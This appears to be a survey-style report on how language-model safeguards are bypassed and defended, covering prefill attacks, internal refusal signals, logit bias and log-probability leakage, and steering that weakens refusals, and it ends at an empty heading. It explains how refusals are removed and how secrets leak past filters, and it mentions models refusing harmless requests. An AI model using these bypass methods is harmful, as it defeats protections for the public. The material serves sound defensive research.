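The weakness was still widespread in early 2026. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made 115 attempts per request, using five versions of the opening from each of 23 writing strategies.

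Two language models judged the answers without seeing the prefill. One rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help with the harmful activity, and the other labelled the answer harmful or not. In the main results, an attempt counted as a success only if the first model rated the answer at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. For the baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times with no prefill and scored the answers in the same way. The attack and the baseline therefore had the same number of tries, unlike those in the jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

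The researchers report two attack success rates for each of six large, recent models. The first is for the single best strategy, and counts a request as a success if any of that strategy's five versions worked. The second counts a request as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked, which represents an attacker with time to try everything. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. When all 115 attempts are counted, the rate was close to 100% for each of these five models.

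DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 tries even without a prefill, so the attack could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most reliably without a prefill, so its rate of over 90% with one is much better evidence that prefilling itself defeats refusals. Larger models generally did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

The sixth model, the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, was more resistant. The best general strategy worked on about 32% of requests, and all 23 together worked on 75%. GPT-OSS 120B, which reasons before it answers, also resisted when the researchers placed the opening in its reasoning, where the full set of strategies worked on only 25% of requests, but not when they placed it in the answer. Openings tailored to a particular model raised the rates further, so the rates for the general strategies understate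 what a determined attacker could achieve.

Several of the reasoning models produced the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the material was usually well organised and detailed. That is the right way to count for someone running the model, who can read everything it writes. A provider that hides the reasoning would show its customer only the refusal.

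The attack sometimes made the model less capable. On a set of maths problems that GPT-OSS 120B normally solved 96.2% of the time, the general strategies lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. This may not make the attack much less dangerous, since many harmful requests call for facts and little reasoning. Most of the 179 requests were of that kind, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

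Success rates were much lower in a test that included commercial models. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested 11 models, some on cloud services and some self-hosted. Where the service accepted a prefill, between 0.5% and 15.7% of attempts succeeded. The attack did not work on three models because the API rejected the prefill. These percentages are not comparable with those of Struppek and colleagues, because Do counted individual attempts and used different harmful requests. If each attempt had an independent 15.7% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success about 57% of the time.

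### What the model represents while it complies

A model that complies after a prefill may still represent the request as harmful. Kwon (2026) examined this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. For each model, Kwon trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of the request and produced a score between 0 and 1. Kwon then added a short prefill and counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases.

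| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Average harm score of requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

On the first of these models, harmless requests scored 0.055 on average. Harmful requests that the model refused without a prefill averaged 0.966, about the same as harmful requests that it answered with a prefill.

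A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prefill comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations the probe reads. Kwon points out that these are identical with and without the attack, which follows from how the models work and needed no experiment. The experiment did show that the probe's scores were high, so the models complied for some reason other than missing the harm in the request. Benign fine-tuning produces a similar split between detecting harm and refusing.

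Searching for stock refusal phrases can overstate compliance, so Kwon also checked samples of the answers. Of 48 answers without a refusal phrase from the smallest Qwen model, 45 had coherent harmful content.

The harm signal was related to what the models did. Kwon used a weaker prefill to get a mixed result, with one model refusing 41 harmful requests and complying with 29. In pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which block of the model the probe read. A strong prefill seems to overwhelm the signal's influence. With only 70 requests, though, differences in topic or tone could account for some of the pattern.

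To find where in the answer refusal fails, Kwon next added the harm signal back into the activations of the smallest Qwen model, across the prefill and the first 18 tokens the model wrote after it. This brought back refusals for 41% of harmful requests. Adding the signal only to the first half of this span, the prefill and about seven further tokens, worked just as well, at 42%. Adding it only to the second half brought back refusals for 6% of requests, even at double strength, and adding it to a single token at the start did so for 9%.

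So the decision depends on more than the first word, but it is largely made within about the first ten. Even the "second half" in this experiment comes very near the start of a normal answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens.

Some of the recovery came from just disturbing the model. In a closely related run, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, and random vectors of the same size restored 14%. Kwon got a cleaner result by subtracting the model's average activations when the attack worked from its average when it refused, then adding the difference during the early part of the answer. This restored refusals for 74% of 100 requests not used in the calculation, while a random vector restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

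These experiments leave open whether the prefill switches off a safety mechanism or just gives the model something to continue. To test this, Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from using the prefill, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Kwon then did the same to the base version of the model, which had received no safety training and so had no refusals to recover. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking a similar amount of information from elsewhere in the prompt left it at 64%. A larger Qwen base model, with 7 billion weights, behaved the same way.

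Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly because a language model tends to continue the text it is given, with a small contribution from safety training. The model depends on this tendency to work at all, so a defence has to counteract it for harmful requests without changing it for everything else.

One defence is to monitor only the model's activations on the request. A prefill cannot change those activations, so the monitor performs exactly as well with one as without. An ordinary input filter has the same advantage. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the main test and none of the ordinary ones, but it transferred poorly to other phrasing. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful requests from the collection used to train it and 0.49 for those from a different collection. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the probe caught more of them,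 but the share of harmless, alarming-sounding requests it flagged rose from 12% to 64%. Jailbreaks that alter the prompt can also change what such a monitor reads.

All these models are small by current standards. When Kwon repeated the basic test on larger scales, the prefill cut refusals from 98% to 24% on a model with 7 billion weights and from 100% to 15% on one with 14 billion. The full set of experiments on where refusal fails covered only Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini. On the 7-billion-weight chat model, blocking the prefill still reduced harmful content but did not clearly bring back refusals.

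### Removing the feature

A provider can stop the attack by rejecting prefills. Anthropic has done this for Claude Mythos Preview and for all models from Claude 4.6 onwards. These models return an error if a request ends with a partial answer for the model to continue. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the same error for that model. Earlier models still accept prefills.

Anthropic's reason is that its models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. It offers a replacement for each use. Developers who need JSON can turn on a feature that makes the answer follow a specified structure, and those who want no introduction can ask for that in the standing instructions. To resume an answer that was cut off, they can quote the end of it in a new user message. To avoid unnecessary refusals, Anthropic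 advises writing a clear prompt, because newer models refuse more appropriately.

OpenAI has a safety reason for not offering prefill. In a forum reply that Do quotes, an OpenAI engineer called the feature useful but wrote that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training."

Rejecting prefills takes few resources to run and does not depend on how well the model was trained. In the Trend Micro test, no attempt reached the three models behind such a check. But every route to the model has to enforce the check. Do found that practice varied between providers, and on Google's Vertex AI it varied between models, so a company that reaches a model through an intermediary should test whether the intermediary accepts prefills. Even where the check is enforced, developers can still insert messages in the model's name earlier in a conversation, which Anthropic's change does not affect.

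### Training deeper refusals

A developer can instead train a model to refuse even when the first words of its answer comply with a harmful request. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, borrow their approach from safety engineering, where a fail-closed system denies access if part of it breaks. They found that current models fail open, meaning that even when a model has several internal signals connected with refusal, removing one is often enough to stop it refusing.

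Their method gives the model spare signals. The computer searches for a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of change across their many numbers, that controls refusal. Adding the pattern makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Training then continues with that direction removed, so the model has to find another way to refuse. The computer finds the new direction, removes both, and repeats the process, ten times in the main experiments. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, each step replaces h with

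h − QQᵀh,

which keeps everything in h except the part lying along those directions. The researchers apply this only to harmful requests during training. On harmless ones, the training keeps the model's token probabilities close to the original's. Nothing is removed when the finished model runs, so all the ways of refusing that it has learned are available together.

Coalson and Hong designed the method to defend against jailbreaks and tested it against prefill attacks as a secondary check. They used it to train five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, then supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer to each of 200 harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

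That average combines very different results. For Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, the rate after training never exceeded 5.5%, and it stayed low as the prefill grew longer. For Llama 3 8B, it was between 83.5% and 87.5%, and that model alone accounts for about 17 of the average's 21.7 points. Yet Llama 3 8B resisted jailbreaks best of the five models, with an average success rate of 0.5% over six attacks, so a developer who had tested it only with prompts would have thought it exceptionally safe. The researchers conclude that some models may need training specifically against prefill.

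The recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 targets prefill more directly than fail-closed training does. Coalson and Hong compared the two methods on jailbreaks, which succeeded an average of 11.1% of the time after recovery training and 1.6% after their fail-closed training. Recovery training also made some models overcautious. Llama 3 8B originally answered 98% of 50 harmless requests that sound harmful. It answered 26% after recovery training and 92% after fail-closed training. Coalson and Hong's prefill test compared fail-closed models only with the original models, so it does not show which method handles prefill better.

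### Restoring refusal during the answer

The third remedy corrects the model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) first tracked two signals through each token of a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through a model into scores for words in its vocabulary. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" gave a refusal score, and words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" gave a harmfulness score. Both scores fell as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal score had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness score was still above that level. Kwon's probe had stopped at the end of the request, so this result extends the finding into the answer.

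J-Anchor takes its bearings before the attack begins. It reads both scores at a token in the marker that opens the model's turn, which comes before any prefill, and does nothing further unless they suggest a harmful request. If they do, it sets a target for the refusal score,

z* = ρ × max(r₀, m₀),

where r₀ and m₀ are the refusal and harmfulness scores at that token and ρ sets the strength of the defence. At each later token t, it compares the current refusal score r_t with the target and adds a correction in proportion to

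max(0, z* − r_t).

The method applies no correction while the model's refusal score is still high, and a large one if the score has collapsed. It calculates the correction separately for several directions connected with refusal, and continues after the prefill ends in case the model drifts back towards compliance.

The researchers tested four models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, using a short prefill and a 500-token prefill. The table gives attack success rates on 313 harmful requests, as judged by a classifier that scored only the newly written text.

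| Model | Short prefill, no defence | Short prefill, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

These are larger and more consistent reductions than fail-closed training achieved, though the two papers used different models, requests and prefills. J-Anchor also caused fairly few extra refusals for honest users. On two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, it raised the first three models' refusal rates by 0 to 5.3 percentage points. Kwon had found that adding a harm signal everywhere, without first checking the request, made a model refuse 40% of harmless requests.

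Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the initial check on the request, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems fell from 87% to 43%. Without the harmfulness score in the target, the success rate of the 500-token attack rose from at most 1% to between 9% and 24% on three sets of requests. Correcting only during the prefill left success rates of 7% to 18%, so the defence also has to act while the model is writing.

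They also replaced the refusal directions with random ones. On three of the models, 34.5% to 49.5% of short-prefill attacks still succeeded, which suggests that restoring refusal specifically mattered. On Gemma 4, random directions cut the rate to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor's. For that model, the benefit may come mostly from disrupting the prefill's influence, as Kwon's random vectors sometimes did. The tests ran both Qwen models with reasoning switched off, so they provide little evidence about prefills placed in a model's reasoning, where Struppek and colleagues found much of the harmful material.

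### When the user runs the model

Of the three remedies, only the trained refusals still apply when someone downloads and runs a model. That person writes the entire sequence the model receives, and no provider can reject a prefill. According to Do, common programs for running models accept prefills by default. A company that serves an open-weight model to customers can add a check that rejects prefills, but it will not restrain the company's administrators or anyone else who has the model files.

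J-Anchor offers no more protection in this setting, even though it acts inside the model, because it is a procedure that runs alongside fixed weights and anyone running the weights can leave it out. They can also leave out a monitor that reads the request. Struppek and colleagues make this point about input and output filters, and conclude that open-weight models have to rely mainly on what training has put into the weights.

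Fail-closed training puts its protection in the model's weights, so every copy includes it. How much it helps against prefill depends heavily on the model, as the results for Llama 3 8B showed. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, so a refusal that goes deeper than the first words would have to withstand fine-tuning as well as prefill.

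## Token probabilities and filters that read only the text

An output filter that reads only text doesn't check the token probabilities behind it. Some APIs return some of these probabilities with the answer, and some also let the caller adjust the logits before the software chooses a token. These two features create different problems for safeguards that work on the text.

### From logits to a single token

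Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens: "tea", "coffee" and "juice". Their logits are 5, 3 and 0. Softmax, the standard formula for token probabilities, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The three exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5, so tea has a probability of 0.876, coffee 0.118 and juice 0.006.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Tea's logit is 2 higher than coffee's, so tea is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as coffee.

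The caller can often adjust how the software draws a token from these probabilities. A temperature of 2 halves the logits before the calculation, which lowers tea to 0.69 and raises coffee to 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 doubles them and raises tea to 0.98. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps tea and coffee, whose probabilities add up to more than 0.9, and never chooses juice.

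If the model samples "tea", a text filter reads only that word. A caller with access to the probabilities sees all three tokens and learns that "coffee" was a plausible alternative and "juice" an unlikely one.

### Log-probabilities and logit bias

APIs usually report the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability. In the example, these are −0.13, −2.13 and −5.13. The gaps between them are 2 and 3, the same as between the logits, so the log-probabilities give the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

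One of OpenAI's APIs lets developers request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. Not every model supports every setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities.

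Developers use log-probabilities to estimate a model's confidence in its output. For example, a program that sorts customer emails into complaints and questions can compare the probabilities of the two labels and send an email to a person when the two probabilities are close.

Logit bias is a number that the caller adds to a token's logit before the softmax calculation. If b_i is the bias on token i, then

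p_i = exp(z_i + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j + b_j).

A bias of 4 on "juice" raises its probability from 0.6% to about 24%. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and says that −100 should ban a token and 100 should make it the only choice. An example on its help page discourages "pot" in a sentence about making soup, so that the model might write "saucepan" instead. OpenAI warns that a banned word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens.

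### Reading probabilities and influencing the choice

A caller who can see token probabilities may get information from them that a filter reading only the text doesn't check. The filter can classify every word correctly and still miss that information, just as a file permission check misses someone who reads the disk directly.

Logit bias lets the caller influence which token the software chooses. The result is still text, so an output filter may still block it. Logit bias threatens refusal training more directly, because it can lower the high logits that a trained model gives to the start of a refusal. Prefill also overrides the model's choice of tokens, but bias is blunter because the same adjustments apply throughout the answer.

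OpenAI's documentation is direct evidence that callers can influence the choice of token. It doesn't establish how often this would produce a useful harmful answer or whether an output filter would catch one. Answering those questions requires tests that score the answers and run them through a filter. Several experiments have examined what token probabilities reveal, but they don't show that an API customer can use these probabilities to get past a working filter.

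### The low-rank property and the 2024 attacks

The best-known attacks using token probabilities extracted details of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues developed them in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) at about the same time as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

Both relied on how a typical model calculates its logits. At the end of its last block, the model has a list of h numbers, its hidden state. It multiplies this list, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to get one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

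z = Wx.

The vocabulary size v may be 100,000 tokens, while h is often only a few thousand. Every set of logits is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the logits occupy at most h dimensions of a v-dimensional space, a property called low rank.

In the example of the three drinks, suppose the hidden state is a single number, and W multiplies it by 5 for tea, 3 for coffee and 0 for juice. A hidden state of 1 gives logits of 5, 3 and 0, and a hidden state of 2 gives 10, 6 and 0. This model can never produce 5, 3 and 1. Anyone who has seen one full set of logits can work out the logits for coffee and juice in another set from the logit for tea.

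In a real model, an observer would need many full sets of logits, produced from different prompts. If Q is the matrix containing them, then

rank(Q) ≤ h,

where the rank is the number of sets that are not combinations of the others. The rank grows as the observer adds new sets until it reaches h, then stops. The stopping point reveals the width of the model, which tends to go with its overall size. The collected logits also reveal W itself, apart from an unknown h × h transformation. Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on six open models and got within one of the true width on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, because the model barely used the other 11 dimensions.

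Commercial APIs did not return full sets of logits, but some let callers combine log-probabilities with logit bias to see tokens beyond the few normally reported. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

Finlayson and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at between 4,600 and 4,650 but published an estimate of 4,096. They chose the lower figure, which is partly a guess, because designers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs would make the width look larger.

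These attacks exposed commercial secrets, but neither team tried to obtain harmful text, so the attacks are not evidence that anyone evaded a filter. The final layer is also a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers.

### OpenAI's change and later leaks

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google introduced a fix after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March. After OpenAI's change, logit bias still influenced which token the software chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities the API reported.

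The change broke at least one legitimate use. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user explained that they had put a strong bias on certain tokens so that the API would report their log-probabilities. After the change, the API reported only the tokens that were most likely without the bias, which might not include the ones the user wanted to compare.

Separating the two features made the attack harder but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues had already found slower ways to recover the differences between logits from the chosen tokens alone. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that an API that withholds logits but lets users bias them can still leak their original values.

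Log-probabilities can also reveal details of the model without the use of logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities from a single request to identify the number format in which a model calculates its logits. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The number format is a minor detail, but the provider had not chosen to disclose it through the API.

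### What the top 20 logits reveal about an image

Logits can also carry information about the model's input that doesn't appear in its answer. The Apple study *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much. The researchers gave three open-weight models an image and asked whether it contained a particular object. They requested a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", which could reveal nothing else about the image.

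One set of images showed between three and ten computer-generated shapes, each with a known colour, size and material. The other was a standard collection of photographs. The researchers trained a simple classifier for each image feature to predict that feature from the logits for the model's first token. They tested the classifiers on images not used in training, so memorising the training images wouldn't help.

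To imitate a commercial API, the researchers hid all but the 20 highest logits for each answer. They replaced each missing value with the lowest visible one, the highest value it could have had. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column shows accuracy when the classifiers use the model's activations, which an API customer would not normally see.

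| Feature | Guessing | "Yes" and "No" logits | Top 20 logits | Several hundred logits | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 14% | 48% | 85% | 85% |
| Size of the object in the question | 50% | 56% | 67% | 87% | 89% |
| Whether a photograph includes a person, when the question was about something else | 50% | 50% | 58% | 92% | 94% |

With several hundred logits, the classifiers did nearly as well as they did with the activations. The top 20 logits revealed much less, but still enough for the classifiers to beat guessing. Some of the accuracy on colour and size came from questions that mentioned them, as in "a blue cylinder". But Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the logits also contained details about the object that were not in the question.

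Objects in the background were harder to identify. With the top 20 logits, accuracy on their colour, size, material and shape ranged from 50% to 57% across the three models, compared with 50% for guessing. A cap of 20 logits therefore removed most of the information about the rest of the scene.

The classifiers did not need many examples with known answers. In a test on two of the tasks, 100 examples were enough to beat guessing, even with only 20 logits, and performance levelled off at about 5,000 examples.

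The study did not test a filter. In many uses of an API, the leak would be harmless because the person who receives the logits supplied the image and can already see it. The leak matters when an application gives the model something the caller isn't meant to see, such as confidential instructions or another person's document.

### Secrets in text that passes a filter

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a filter in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They placed a four-digit PIN in a model's standing instructions, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random numbers. A hidden PIN slightly changes the probability of every number the model might write, even when the model leaves the PIN out of its answer.

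The observer in this study had a copy of the model's weights and knew roughly how the instructions were worded. For each possible PIN, the observer could calculate how likely the model was to produce the lists it wrote. The best guess was the PIN that made those lists most likely. One list gave only a weak clue, but the clues added up over many lists.

Before trying to recover a PIN, the researchers removed every list that contained it, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Each PIN had 10,000 possible values. Using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and the correct PIN was among their top five guesses for 36. The test was stricter than normal use in this respect, because a real filter might not know which secret to look for.

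Instructions to the model helped only partly. In an easier test, the observer had to use a single list to work out which of four PINs the model had, if any. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The observer was right 79.2% of the time with the ordinary secrecy instruction, and 44.0% when the instructions warned the model that someone would audit its answers for leaks.

This is direct evidence that text can pass a strict filter and still carry a secret. It is weaker evidence about log-probabilities from an API, because the observer calculated the probabilities from the model's weights instead of getting them from an API. The main results come from one model, Qwen3-8B. In smaller checks, the method recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen3-8B's lists with either of those models worked much less well, so an observer without the weights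 of the model that wrote the text would have a harder task. Both the secret and the answers were numbers, and the method failed completely when the task left the model little choice about what to write.

### Returning fewer probabilities

A provider can reduce the number of log-probabilities it returns. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of how APIs leak training data, treats access as a scale from no probabilities to every logit, and gives 20 as the typical maximum. The Apple results suggest that the number matters a great deal. Cutting the logits from several hundred to 20 hid most of the background, and cutting them to two hid nearly everything except the answer.

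Returning only a short list of token log-probabilities is a much less effective defense if the caller can change which tokens appear on it. Carlini and colleagues showed that a caller who could use logit bias to affect the returned value could recover logits from just one log-probability per request, although with less precision.

Callers can also estimate probabilities that the API doesn't return by repeating a request and counting the answers. Over 1,000 requests, the three-drink model will answer "tea" about 876 times, "coffee" 118 times and "juice" 6 times. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that repeated sampling can expose the same information as log-probabilities. Each answer could pass a text filter. Removing the probabilities from the API makes them harder to obtain, so it works best alongside limits on how many requests an account can send.

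### Keeping bias and probabilities separate

Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper when callers could use bias and log-probabilities together. Keeping them separate, as OpenAI did, preserves most ordinary uses of each. Developers can still discourage a word or check the model's confidence, but they can't request the probability of any token they choose.

Preventing outsiders from recovering full sets of logits also deprives auditors of a way to detect changes to a model. Finlayson and colleagues wanted outsiders to have this ability because the space the logits occupy acts as a signature for the model. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden instruction or retrained part of the model. If the space changes as well, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. They argued that these benefits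 outweighed the harm to providers and that companies might choose to leave the access in place.

But auditors can detect many changes without full logits. Chauvin and colleagues send a model a one-letter prompt, request a single token of output, and record the log-probabilities. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers average each token's log-probability over several requests and compare the averages from two dates:

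S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where ā_i and b̄_i are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens. A large S suggests that the model or the system running it has changed.

The researchers tested the log-probability method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but none of the methods they compared was good at detecting LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 overall, compared with 0.878 for repeating a short algebra test and 0.670 for comparing samples of longer answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer answers.

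This kind of monitoring needs only the ordinary list of top tokens, with no bias. The researchers used it to watch 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. A provider that separates the two features can therefore make model extraction harder while leaving auditors a cheap way to notice unannounced changes. For most providers, this seems better than removing log-probabilities altogether.

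### Removing access

A provider that never offers logit bias avoids the attacks that depend on it. According to Carlini and colleagues' blog post, Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias. Removing logit bias also takes away the caller's direct control over the choice of token, while separating the features leaves that control in place. Without logit bias, developers lose a way to block unwanted words, force an answer into a fixed format or imitate some effects of fine-tuning.

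Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing bias with a list of banned tokens. This would stop their attack and preserve some uses of bias, but the caller could still influence the answer somewhat. In the example, banning "tea" raises the probability of "coffee" from 12% to 95%. A block list therefore protects the model's secrets better than its refusals.

Removing log-probabilities would eliminate the most convenient way to read information that isn't in the text, but repeated sampling would still be possible. Removing them would also end the easiest form of outside monitoring.

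A provider can also add random noise to the logits. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on the tokens for numbers only. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise and none with stronger noise, although the noisy and noise-free tests used weights stored at different precision. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.30 to 8.80 with moderate noise and 10.27 with stronger noise. When they added the same noise to every token, perplexity rose to 19.3 with moderate noise and 252 with stronger noise, which would make the model far less useful. Targeted noise works only if the provider knows which tokens might carry the secret.

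Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records out of any context the model uses to answer outsiders. An application can check a password in ordinary software and tell the model only whether the check succeeded. The model's probabilities then can't reveal the password, whatever the API returns.

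## Activation steering and the internal signal for refusal

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. It acts below the logits and well below the conversation, where refusal training has its effect. Developers mostly steer for harmless reasons, such as getting output in a particular format, but refusals depend on the same activations, so this steering can accidentally weaken them.

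### How steering works

A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each activation at a chosen block of the model. If h is the list of activations for a token, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength, steering replaces h with

h + αv.

The weights stay the same. A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

Developers usually find v by comparing two sets of text. To make a model answer in JSON, for example, they can give it many pairs of requests, such as "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format", and record its activations for each. The average difference in activations represents whatever the extra words changed, which is mainly the format. Other comparisons give vectors for honesty, flattery or a particular persona. A vector made this way also includes anything else that tended to differ between the two sets, and the calculation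 doesn't keep it separate from the activations that refusals depend on.

Steering appeals to developers because it takes little compute and time. They can build a vector from a few hundred examples or fewer, apply it without retraining the model, and switch it on for one customer and off for another.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

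Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. In every model it tested, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

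Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording. For example, a direction taken from questions that treat the model as a person made a model stress that it was not human. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, plus others specific to certain topics or styles. Removing the safety-related direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

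The single direction is therefore a good approximation for changing how often a model refuses, but it leaves out some of what refusals depend on. The three models Joad and colleagues studied had 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may differ. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to begin refusals in more varied ways can spread the signal out and make it harder to remove.

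### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

In most research on steering and safety, the attacker controls the steering vector. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary situation, in which the provider steers its own model to make it more useful and the attacker can only send prompts.

The researchers made two vectors from harmless data. The compliance vector, meant to stop needless refusals, came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a helpful reply and a refusal. The JSON vector came from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON. Both worked as intended on the three small open-weight models tested. In Gemma 7B, the compliance vector reduced the refusal rate for harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

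The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests without disguising them. The compliance vector raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised it on Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama 2 7B without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

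Xiong and colleagues used two judges (a small classifier and a language model trained for the task) to count refusals on a second set of harmful requests.

| Model | Judge | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Classifier | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B | Language model | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | Language model | 86% | 83% | 30% |
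| Gemma 7B | Classifier | 85% | 70% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B | Language model | 90% | 85% | 68% |

Refusals fell in every comparison with either judge, but the size of the drop depended on the judge. The two judges' refusal rates for Llama 3 8B differed by 61 percentage points even before steering, and the JSON vector reduced refusals by only 3 to 5 points according to the language model judge.

### Two explanations

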